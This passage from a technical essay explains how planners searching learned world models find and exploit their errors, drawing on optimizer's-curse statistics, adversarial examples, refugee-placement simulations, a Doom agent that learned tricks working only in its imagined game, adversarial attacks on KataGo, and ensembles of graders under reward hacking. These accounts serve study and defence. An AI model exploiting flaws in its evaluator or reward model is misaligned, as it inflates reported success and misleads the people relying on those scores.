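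The effective number need not be whole. *Fractal Characterizations of MAX Statistical Distribution in Genetic Association Studies* (2009) mentions a case of 1.5 effective tests. The number also depends on how it is defined, so one that suits one purpose can be badly wrong for another. For ten alternatives with a correlation of 0.8, matching the expected overstatement gives a number between two and three. *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on* (2016) reviews several methods that use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix instead. One, based on the variance of the eigenvalues, gives 4.2 for the same ten alternatives. Another counts the eigenvalues needed to explain 99.5% of the variation and gives ten.

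Particle physicists have studied the continuous case, because they often look for a new particle without knowing its mass. A chance bump anywhere in the range could pass for a discovery, which they call the look-elsewhere effect. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, calculate a trial factor, the probability of a bump of a given height anywhere in the range divided by its probability at one fixed mass. In the simplest case it is approximately

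1 + √(π/2) · N · Z,

where N is the effective number of independent regions and Z is the height of the bump in standard deviations. Ten regions give a trial factor of about 39 for a bump of three standard deviations and 64 for one of five. The factor exceeds ten because, as *The Greedy Bump Bias* (2026) explains, the search also adjusts the position within each region. According to *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), the searches for the Higgs boson had trial factors of about 20 to 30, and a wider mass range or a finer resolution increases the number of independent points.

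A planner searches in many more dimensions. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a steering angle and a speed, and the error changes substantially whenever one of these twenty numbers moves by half its range. The plan space then contains about 2²⁰, or a million, regions with distinct errors, even though neighbouring plans have almost identical errors. A planner that samples a few hundred similar plans will encounter only a few of these errors, but one that keeps refining its best plans can move into other regions as it seeks higher predicted scores.

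### Why test sets last longer than expected

Machine-learning researchers have compared thousands of image classifiers on the same few test sets. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) argues that similarity between the classifiers limits how much the winners owe to luck. Here the classifiers are the alternatives, and the choice of test images is the shared source of error. If two classifiers get the same images right and wrong, a lucky draw of images helps both equally.

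Among 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a pair was right or wrong together on an average of 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. At the classifiers' average accuracy of 75.6%, agreement of 85% corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.59. The standard calculation guarantees a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the truth when 257,397 classifiers share the 50,000 test images. Accounting for similarity raises the number of classifiers that can share them about fourfold.

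The guarantee covers classifiers chosen before anyone sees a test result. If someone uses earlier results to design the next classifier, the possible error with k classifiers and n images grows as √(k/n) instead of √(log k/n). For a thousand classifiers and 50,000 images, that is 14 percentage points instead of about one, ignoring constants. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity still helps if a small set of classifiers resembles everything the researcher might try. They also ran an automated search over network designs, and its twenty highest-scoring designs agreed with one another on 97.6% of images.

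Researchers collected new test images for ImageNet using the original procedure. Accuracy generally dropped, but the classifiers that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. An offset would have roughly this effect, since the old scores were too high but the better classifiers still had higher scores.

### The same correlation, different results

The average correlation between errors is a poor guide to what a search will find. The table compares three invented models that score a million equally good plans. Its values are in standard deviations of a typical plan's error.

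| Pattern of errors | Average correlation | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of plans has a correlation of 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.44 |
| Two halves, with identical errors within each and independent errors between them | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Identical errors everywhere, except that the 1% of plans with a fast corner share an additional error with a standard deviation of 10 | 0.98 | 3.99 |

The third model has by far the highest correlation and also the largest overstatement. With that model, a planner restricted to straight roads would have an expected overstatement of zero, because only the offset would remain. A planner that can add corners will choose them whenever the additional error is positive. The damage therefore depends on how the error varies from plan to plan and on whether the search can reach the plans that the model overrates, not on correlation by itself.

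## Why does a search find errors that ordinary testing misses?

An ordinary test of a world model samples plans, compares each estimate with the true value, and measures the average error. A planner instead searches for the plans with the highest estimates. When plans have many dimensions, the two procedures can encounter errors of very different sizes in the same model.

### A linear example

Suppose each plan x is a unit vector in 10,000 dimensions, meaning a list of 10,000 numbers whose squares add up to one. The numbers might be a robot's motor commands at successive moments. The model's error is e(x) = δ·x, where δ is a fixed unit vector and the dot product multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. The error is 1 for a plan that points in the same direction as δ and 0 for a plan at right angles to it.

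The squares of a random plan's 10,000 numbers average 1/10,000, so its typical error is 0.01. In this many dimensions, almost every random plan is nearly at right angles to δ. The largest of a million normal draws averages about 4.9 standard deviations, so the worst of a million random plans has an error of about 0.05. Random sampling would need about 10²³ plans to find an error of 0.1, and more than 10⁶⁰⁰ to find one of 0.5. A gradient search computes the direction in which the error rises fastest, which here is always δ, and moves the plan that way until the error reaches 1.0.

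A planner can't see the error separately, so it climbs the estimate. Let the true value be w·x, where w also has length one and is at right angles to δ. (Here w is a vector, not the shrinkage weight.) The estimate is then (w + δ)·x, and it is highest for the plan

x\* = (w + δ)/√2.

The model predicts a value of √2, or about 1.41, for x\*, but the plan's true value is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The best available plan is x = w, which is worth 1.0, so choosing x\* gives a regret of about 0.29. The model estimates the value of x = w correctly, but its estimate for x\* is higher.

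Gradient search is still worth doing. If the planner instead took the best-looking of a million random plans, the model would predict a value of 0.07, but the plan would actually be worth 0.03. Gradient search overstates the value by far more, but the plan it finds is worth about twenty times as much.

### Corrections that count alternatives

With σ = 0.01 and a million plans, the earlier limit of σ√(2 ln n) on the expected overstatement is about 0.05. Because the estimate is linear, the planner in the example can query just 10,000 plans, one for each dimension, and calculate the optimum from the results. Correcting for 10,000 alternatives would subtract about 0.04 from the prediction, but the overstatement is 0.71.

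The formula is correct, but like the guarantee for image classifiers, it covers only a list fixed in advance. The planner builds its final plan from the model's outputs, so the relevant list includes every plan it could have built. For the formula to allow an error of 1.0, n would have to be about e⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 10²¹⁷¹. The number of plans a planner has scored is therefore a very poor guide to how much error it may have found.

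Shrinkage does much better here. On random plans, true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 0.01, so the shrinkage weight is one half and the forecast for x\* is 0.71, which is exactly right. The weight depends on the ratio of error to real differences in value, which in this example is the same for x\* as for random plans.

But this works only because random plans vary equally in all directions. Suppose the test plans come from records that vary only a tenth as much along δ as in other directions, perhaps because drivers rarely took corners fast. The test errors then have a standard deviation of 0.001, and the estimates correlate at 0.995 with the true values. An analyst would calculate a shrinkage weight of 0.99 and forecast 1.40 for x\*, which is still worth 0.71. To find the problem, the analyst would have to test plans that differ along δ, and nothing in the records identifies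 that direction.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a search to find tiny changes to an image that made a network misclassify it. They called the changed images adversarial examples and described them as "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. One digit-reading network still classified all its training images correctly after they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Changes of only 0.058 found by search made it misclassify every image.

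Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with essentially the same arithmetic as the linear example. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixels, and the search may change each pixel by at most ε. The search raises the score most by moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds εmn if the weights have an average size of m. Random changes mostly cancel, so they typically change the score by only about εm√n if the weights are similar in size. The search's effect is therefore about √n times as large, which is 28 times for a digit image of 784 pixels and 100 times in 10,000 dimensions.

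"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% when each pixel was shifted by 0.25 in the direction that made an error more likely. Training with random noise did little to prevent these errors. A larger network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images after ordinary training and 86.2% after training with random noise of the same size, but only 17.9% after training on adversarial images.

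Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these errors come from real patterns in the data rather than from accidents of fitting that more data would remove. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the correct label y, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. They call it robust if the correlation remains after an adversary makes the worst small change to each image. A useful but non-robust feature helps the classifier on ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse it with a change that people don't notice.

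To test this, they altered images slightly so that a standard classifier assigned each to a wrong class, and then relabelled the images with those wrong classes. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained on these images did well on the original, correctly labelled test images. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in unaltered images.

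A world model can learn fragile features in the same way. In records of human driving, smooth steering might go with good outcomes because careful drivers steer smoothly. A model that predicts good outcomes from smooth steering would do well on held-out records, where the pattern also holds. But a planner can produce smooth steering that leads into a wall.

Some adversarial examples don't use such features and instead exploit a blind spot in one trained network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) isolate these in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They generated examples designed not to fool other networks with the same training, then applied flips, crops, rotations and colour changes. The network went back to the correct label for about 86% of them. After the same changes, 95% of examples from a standard attack kept the wrong label.

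Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that the linear explanation does not easily explain why attacks that take many small steps work better than those that take one. They propose an explanation based on how much of the space of images a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident in a class, such as "cat". For small photographs made of 3,072 numbers, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20. Any image is therefore close to one that the network would confidently classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those whose classes had fewer dimensions were harder to fool, but even in the most robust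 network, classes had about 250 dimensions.

High dimension alone may not explain these errors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tests geometric theories and reports that experiments violate some of their key assumptions. The latest explanations concern superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that training on adversarial images makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, cautions that a formula for attacking overlapping features does not prove that overlap causes the vulnerability.

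### How far the analogy goes

Planners and adversarial attacks both search the inputs of a model that did well on a test, and both can reach inputs that the test sample hardly covered. But an attacker looks for error, while a planner looks for a high estimate, part of which is real value, so a planner won't necessarily choose an adversarial plan even if one exists. In the linear example, the planner's choice has an error of 0.71, while an attacker could find a plan with an error of 1.0. If δ were a tenth as long, an attacker could still find a plan with a hundred times the typical error, but the planner's choice would have a true value of 0.995 and an estimate only 0.01 higher.

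The planner's advantage can disappear as the search gets stronger. True values usually have an upper limit (for example, no route can be faster than the vehicle allows), but a model's estimates for strange plans may not. Once a planner has found most of the available value, any further rise in the estimate has to come from error.

The two searches also differ in how far they go. Attackers make small changes so that the correct label stays the same and the network's error is obvious. A planner has no reason to stay near a recorded plan, and both the true value and the error change as it moves away. Training a model to resist small changes therefore offers little protection against distant plans. Salvatore and colleagues' procedure is closer to planning because it starts from noise and can move any distance.

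Many plans have far fewer dimensions than an image. The ten-step driving plan in the previous section had only twenty. In the linear example with twenty dimensions, the worst of a million random plans has an error of about 0.85, close to the maximum of 1.0. A tester who samples such plans evenly would therefore find most of the error that a gradient search can find, though a tester who samples from past records might not. The experiments in the next section show how much error real planners find.

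### A line fitted to a tent

A search can do harm even when it chooses a single number using a straight-line model. Bastani and colleagues, who wrote the refugee-placement study, give an example. Suppose t is the dose of a drug, from 0 to 1. The benefit rises linearly from zero to a peak of 100 at dose t₀, then falls linearly to zero at the full dose, so its graph is a lopsided tent. The analyst has unlimited, noiseless data from patients who received random doses, and fits a line through the origin.

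The best-fitting line has a slope of 50(1 + t₀) and is highest at the full dose, where the true benefit is zero. If the peak is at t₀ = 1 − ε, its mean squared error over all doses is 100² × ε(4 − ε)/12, which goes to zero as the peak approaches the full dose.

| Dose with the greatest benefit | Typical error over all doses | Predicted benefit of the full dose | True benefit of the full dose |
|---|---|---|---|
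| 0.5 | 38 | 75 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 5.8 | 99.5 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.58 | 99.995 | 0 |

The typical error is the root mean square. As the model gets more accurate on average, it overstates the benefit of the chosen dose by more. Random doses give an average benefit of 50. The model in the last row predicts that its chosen dose will double this, but that dose would actually give no benefit. The prediction doesn't look suspicious, because a slightly lower dose really does give a benefit of 100.

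The line fails because it belongs to the wrong family of models, a problem statisticians call misspecification. Bastani and colleagues admit that a benefit that collapses just before the full dose is rather artificial, but they needed it because the example has only one dimension. With many patient characteristics and treatments, a simple model can be wrong about many rare combinations without any sudden drop in benefit.

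### Regularization

An analyst could avoid misspecification by using a more flexible model, but such models need regularization. The second example shows how regularization can create a false gain even when the model family contains the true model.

Suppose an agency places refugees in city A or city B. A refugee's weekly earnings, relative to the average, are $100 times a standardized skill score x, plus noise, and the city makes no difference. The analyst's model includes an effect of skill and an additional effect of skill in B. Because almost all past refugees went to B, the data show that these two effects add up to $100 but give little information about the size of each.

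Ridge regression, a common form of regularization, penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. For two effects that total $100, the penalty is smallest when each is $50. The model then predicts correctly in B, where it has nearly all its data, but in A it predicts only half the true effect of skill. A refugee with a skill score of −1 earns $100 less than average in either city, but the model predicts a shortfall of only $50 in A. It therefore recommends A for everyone with below-average skill and predicts an average gain of about $20 per refugee, when the true gain is zero.

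Retraining on another sample gives nearly the same division, so the model looks stable. Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the average prediction error can go to zero while the false gain stays above a fixed amount. In their construction, the share of refugees in A falls as the total rises. If the share stayed the same and the analyst relaxed the penalty as data accumulated, the false gain would eventually disappear, so more data can fix this example but not the tent example.

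### Why splitting the data does not help

Suppose model A, trained on one half of the data, chooses the plan x_A, and model B, trained on the other half, evaluates it. Write each model's error as b(x), which both halves of the data produce, plus noise that is peculiar to one half and averages to zero. B's noise had no influence on the choice, so

E[V_B(x_A) − v(x_A)] = E[b(x_A)].

Splitting removes the noise from the evaluation and leaves b, the systematic error. A's estimates also contain b, so its search tends to choose plans for which b is high.

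In the linear example, suppose half of δ's squared length is systematic and half is noise, and the two models' noise vectors are at right angles to each other and to everything else, as independent random vectors in 10,000 dimensions nearly are. Model A predicts 1.41 for its chosen plan, B predicts 1.06, and the plan is worth 0.71, so splitting removes half the overstatement.

With unlimited data the noise disappears, and both models predict 1.22 for a plan worth 0.82. The plan is better than before, but B now overstates its value by 0.41 instead of 0.35, because without noise the search follows the systematic error more closely. The two models also agree perfectly, which an analyst could easily mistake for confirmation. The tent example has no noise, so both halves produce the same line and splitting removes none of the error.

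### A simulation with no possible gain

To see whether this matters for methods in actual use, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee placement in the United States. They generated refugees whose age, education, country of origin and other characteristics matched published frequencies, and placed them at random in 43 locations. Each person's chance of finding work was the average of a score for the person and a score for the location. Some people and places did better than others, but no one was especially suited to any particular place. When every location is full, moving people around changes who finds work but not the expected number who do.

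In each simulation, a model learned from 33,000 refugees and then assigned 1,000 new ones to the locations where it predicted the most employment. The researchers ran 250 simulations with each of three kinds of model, and the average estimated gain was positive for all three. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, had the largest estimated gain, at around 60%. Published studies of refugee placement had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

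One of those studies had tested its result by retraining its model, a regularized logistic regression, on many resampled versions of the data. In the simulation, this check did not reduce the false gain from that kind of model. It reduced the false gain from the boosted trees but left it large. It removed most of the error for "honest" random forests, but not under other settings of the simulation, so the researchers warn against treating any of the three model types as safe. Inverse probability weighting, which used actual outcomes, gave estimates that were right on average but varied too much to be useful with 1,000 refugees.

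They think the problem is worst with a medium amount of data. Refugee agencies have enough records to train a model that passes the usual checks, but few records of any particular kind of person in any particular place, and the optimizer picks out those specific combinations of person and place.

### How common the practice is

Bastani and colleagues also searched ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal in the field, for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to optimize a decision and report an improvement. They used a language model to narrow 875 search results to 111 by title and abstract, then read those in full. Of the 55 papers that qualified, 53 used a model to calculate the improvement, and 35 of these used the same model they had used to choose the decision.

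The most common defenses of the reported figures were the model's accuracy (25 papers) and its stability (19), but the examples of the tent and the two cities show that neither is enough. Only four papers used a separate evaluation model trained on separate data. The survey covers only papers from one journal that report a gain in the abstract, so the proportion may be lower elsewhere. It also doesn't show how many of the 53 improvements were false, since a gain estimated by an unreliable method can still be real.

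### The reply from the refugee researchers

Bansak and colleagues proposed algorithmic refugee placement in 2018, and the simulation imitated their method and one other. The critics sent the group their argument before publishing it, and the group responded by re-evaluating its assignments with real outcomes. An American agency had placed refugees almost at random, so some had happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) used these cases in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*.

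In the original data, 33.7% of refugees had found work, and the model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Three estimates of the gain based on real outcomes were 9.6, 10.8 and 14.2 points. With newer data and a different type of model, the predicted gain was 8.4 points and the corresponding estimates were 8.5, 8.6 and 4.3 points. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce their original results.

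They suggest that regularization may have helped them. If it reduces the differences between locations, the model can still identify good matches while understating how good they are. In the two-city example, regularization created a difference where none existed. The direction of the bias depends on the true pattern, which is what the analyst is trying to learn.

The simulation and the reply are compatible. Bastani and colleagues state that their results don't prove the real assignments ineffective, only that the method would show a gain whether or not they worked. The new estimates make it more likely that placement by algorithm helps, but they are imprecise. Across ten versions of the analysis, 6 of the 30 confidence intervals extend below zero. For the original data, the three intervals are −4.5 to 23.6 points, 1.1 to 20.6 and −0.4 to 28.8. All three include 6.6 points, and if that were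 the true gain, the model would have overstated the benefit by a factor of two.

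## What happens when planners search a single learned model?

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a video game and then ran it in the real game. The game is based on the shooter Doom, and the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the game.

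An agent moving at random played 10,000 games. One network learned from recordings of these games to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. A search procedure then adjusted a small controller with 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible in the game simulated by the second network.

In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting at all in some games. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it vanish with certain movements. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the second network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

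The second network predicts a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls the randomness of samples from it. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each controller in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
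| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

A random player scores about 210 in the real game, so training at the two lowest temperatures produced no improvement over random play. At 0.10, the imagined monsters never shoot, whatever the player does, because the model never samples the outcomes in which a fireball appears. Almost any controller then gets a nearly perfect imagined score, so the search cannot distinguish good controllers from bad ones. This error is systematic, since replaying the imagined game gives the same result.

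A higher temperature brings the fireballs back. It probably also makes tricks less reliable, because a controller can't count on reaching the exact internal state that a trick needs. But the randomness doesn't correct the model. At 1.15 the imagined game is harder than the real one, with erratic fireballs and occasional deaths for no visible reason, and at 1.30 it is so hard that the controller learns less. Someone choosing a temperature by imagined score would have picked 0.10, which did worst of the five in the real game, where 1.15 did best.

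### Choosing among 256 action sequences

*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) tested a planner that pushes a T-shaped block onto a target in simulation. At each step, the planner takes a 12-step plan from a policy that imitates recorded demonstrations and adds random variations to make 256 candidates. It scores them with one learned model and carries out only the first action of the best-scoring candidate. The simulator can replay any candidate from the same state, so Pandya could measure the regret and overstatement of each choice.

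One version of the model learned from 206 demonstrations alone. The other also learned from 48,104 simulated transitions, which Pandya made by disturbing the demonstrated actions and recording the results. The table gives averages over 15 training runs. Regret and overstatement are in units of roughly one pixel.

| Measure | Demonstrations only | With disturbed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded actions | 0.011 | 0.012 |
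| Prediction error for the block on random actions | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Rank correlation between estimated and true cost | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Regret | 7.56 | 2.77 |
| Overstatement | 5.93 | 2.27 |
| Overlap of block and target, imitation policy alone | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| Overlap of block and target, with search | 43.8% | 78.4% |

The two models would have scored about the same in a test on recorded actions. On random actions, the first model was slightly worse than assuming the robot did nothing. Searching with that model made the robot perform much worse than the imitation policy it started from.

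The additional data did not remove the overstatement. When the second model controlled the robot, it predicted 10.9 pixels of progress for the plans it chose, but those plans achieved only 1.2. Pandya then replaced parts of the planner with the exact simulator. Using the simulator to score the same kind of learned proposals raised the overlap by 12.2 percentage points, with a gain in every training run. Generating the proposals from exact states but keeping the learned scores made no detectable difference.

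Some of the failures had little to do with the model. A variant that started each search from its previous plan, rather than from a new proposal by the imitation policy, reached only 51.1% overlap when it searched with the better model and 49.4% when it searched with the exact simulator.

The model is deterministic, so its errors recur at every query, but these averages don't show how much of the error would change with retraining. Both versions started with the same parameters and had the same number of training updates, so the effect of the additional data suggests that gaps in the demonstrations were a major source of error.

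### Errors that affect decisions

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small world where they could choose which predictions would be wrong. An agent on an eight-by-eight grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractors, such as a color that has no effect.

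Their measure, decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE), is the average over many starting states of

(1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ(ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)²,

where ŝₜⱼ is the predicted value of number j after t steps, sₜⱼ is its actual value after the same actions, and H is the number of steps, here ten. The weight wⱼ reflects how much a change in number j alters the best achievable value, so it is zero for the distractors. Giving all twelve numbers equal weight produces the ordinary total error.

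They made 48 models by adding random noise to the true rules, in varying amounts on the relevant numbers and the distractors. The planner compared all 256 sequences of four moves. Using a model with a total error of 0.151, all of it on distractors, the planner reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as with a model with no added noise. Using another with a total error of 0.152, mostly on relevant numbers, it succeeded 37% of the time. Across the 48 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for DRPE.

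Small errors did not reduce success, even when they affected relevant numbers, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell. Success stayed at 97% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 cells, then fell to 85% at 0.2 and 46% at 0.3. Noise on relevant numbers also reduced success more when the planner planned further ahead, because errors accumulate with every predicted step.

These models draw new noise for every prediction, so the 37% result is much like the classical curse, and averaging repeated predictions should reduce the problem. The learned models failed differently. One was trained on 12,000 random moves, which hardly ever included picking up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the model predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", but the door opens only above 0.5. Every route to the goal therefore appeared to fail, and the agent never reached it. The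 model's average errors were small on all the relevant numbers, and repeating the prediction would have given 0.19 each time. Undervaluing the good plans was enough to cause the planner's regret, even without overvaluing any others.

DRPE didn't detect such failures either. Neither DRPE nor total error reliably ranked the seven learned models. A model trained to predict only the six relevant numbers had the lowest DRPE but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its predictions drifted away from its training data as it ran on its own output. Both measures average over recorded behavior, not over the plans the search will choose. DRPE also requires someone to know which numbers matter. An attempt to estimate the weights from data put about 40% of the weight on distractors.

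### Go, where the rules are exact

The rules of Go determine exactly what each move does, so a Go program has to learn only which moves look promising and how likely a position is to lead to a win. KataGo, a leading open-source program, combines a network that makes these estimates with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

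Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat a fixed version of KataGo, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs. Against KataGo, it lets KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captures them. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

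This error is systematic, and other superhuman programs make it too. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, normally an overwhelming advantage. Many people had used KataGo since 2019, but the team knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

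More search makes KataGo harder to beat. It searches with the exact rules of Go, so looking further ahead replaces some of the network's guesses with the actual results of moves, whereas each additional step in a learned world model can add prediction error. Even with ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the first, KataGo's developer had started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. In the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program they built with a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. They then trained new attackers against each of the three resulting programs.

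| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defense | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo 2022, no defense | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
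| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries differ, so the rows don't rank the defenses. The 27% figure is from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work. Training on known attacks protected the programs against those attacks, but new adversaries won with rings of a different size or with different stones inside them. People can easily handle all these variants. The defenses still made attacks harder. One adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the nine-round defender, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

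The transformer was also vulnerable, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself and so never meets an opponent with a different style.

The volunteer project that trains KataGo added two stronger networks in March and April 2026, but nobody seems to have published a test of new adversaries against them. In August 2026 the Chinese news site Ifeng reported the opinion of Ke Jie, a former world champion, that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool.

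### When planning on one model works

A planner can work well on a learned model and still do worse than imitation. Ha and Schmidhuber's best controller beat the previous top score of 820 in the fireball game, although it had trained only in the model's imagined version. Pandya's planner with the broader data matched simple imitation on overlap and finished the task more often, in 32.8% of attempts against 23.3%, but it had no detectable advantage over a carefully tuned imitation policy. In a second task, opening a door, broader data raised the planner's success rate from 78.6% to 88.2%, while imitation alone reached 98.6%.

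These successes share several features, including training data that resemble the plans being compared. Random play covered the fireball game well enough because the game is simple, and Pandya's additional data recorded the effects of actions close to the demonstrated ones. Pandya's planner also stayed near a familiar policy by starting each search from that policy's proposal. By contrast, the search in the previous section's linear example could move far along a direction that the records hardly covered.

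Short horizons help by giving errors fewer steps to accumulate. Cybertronai's small reproduction of the fireball experiment cut off imagined games after 40 steps because recorded games averaged only about 22. Pandya's planner looked 12 steps ahead but carried out only one action before observing the real state again. Frequent observation can limit the damage even from persistent errors. In *Not All Errors Matter*, with noise of 0.35 cells on the relevant numbers, the success rate was 33% when the noise was independent from step to step, 29% at intermediate persistence, and 51% when it was highly persistent.

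Fresh data can correct errors that the search has found. The 2020 program MuZero learned its own models of chess, shogi and Go and played all three at a superhuman level. A 2024 analysis cited in *Not All Errors Matter* found that MuZero's model was accurate for the kind of play it had trained on but poor for unfamiliar policies. MuZero could succeed anyway because it kept training on games that its own search had produced. KataGo also trains on its own games, but self-play rarely produces positions that neither side seeks out, and the ring attack exploited such positions.

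## Which errors does averaging several models remove, and which remain?

Collecting new data on the plans a search prefers takes time and may damage the robot. An easier safeguard is to train several models and score each plan by the average of their estimates. How much averaging helps depends on how different the models' mistakes are.

### Common and member-specific error

Write the error of ensemble member j on plan x as

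eⱼ(x) = c(x) + uⱼ(x),

where c(x) is the common error, which every member has, and uⱼ(x) is the error peculiar to member j. Suppose that each member's error has variance σ² over the plans, and that the member-specific errors are uncorrelated with one another and with the common error. Two members' errors then move together only through c(x), so the correlation across models, ρₘ, is the common error's share of the variance. The common error has variance ρₘσ² and each member-specific error has variance (1 − ρₘ)σ².

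Averaging M members leaves c(x) as it was and divides the variance of the rest by M. The variance of the average's error is therefore

σ²[ρₘ + (1 − ρₘ)/M].

With M fully independent models it would be σ²/M. The effective number of models, meaning the number of independent ones that would give the same variance, is

M / [1 + (M − 1)ρₘ].

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models gives an error variance of 0.68σ², equivalent to averaging about 1.5 independent models. Averaging fifty gives 0.608σ², equivalent to about 1.6. Adding more models cannot reduce the variance below 0.6σ², the equivalent of 1.67 independent models. Compared with a single model, averaging five reduces the standard deviation of the error by 18%, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by 23%.

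### The same search with an ensemble

In the linear search example, the true value of a plan was w·x and the model's error was δ·x, where w and δ were perpendicular unit vectors. Now suppose each member's error vector is still a unit vector, but is the sum of a vector shared by all members, with squared length 0.6, and a vector of its own, with squared length 0.4. The shared and individual vectors are all perpendicular to one another and to w. Averaging M members then gives an error vector with squared length s = 0.6 + 0.4/M. By the same calculation as before, the planner chooses a plan with an estimated value of √(1 + s) and a true value of 1/√(1 + s).

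| Members | s | Estimate of the chosen plan | True value | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.608 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 1.26 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Five members bring most of the available improvement, but two thirds of the original overstatement remains even with an unlimited number.

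Comparing the members' estimates for the chosen plan won't reveal the error, because all five estimates are 1.30, which is 0.52 too high. The estimates do differ noticeably on random plans, where the member-specific errors have a standard deviation of 0.006, against 0.01 for the true values. But the plan with the highest average estimate is equally aligned with each member's own error vector, so every member overestimates it by the same amount. Real ensembles are less symmetrical, so their estimates wouldn't match exactly.

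### What disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how the average relates to disagreement in panels of models that grade a language model's answers. They treat the M estimates of one item as a point in M-dimensional space. The average changes only when the point moves along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which shifts every estimate equally, while disagreement changes only when the point moves at right angles to that direction. An error shared equally by all the models moves the point along (1, 1, …, 1), so disagreement cannot reveal it.

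If the members have no offsets of their own, the expected disagreement, measured as the mean squared distance of the estimates from their average, is

σ²(1 − ρₘ)(M − 1)/M.

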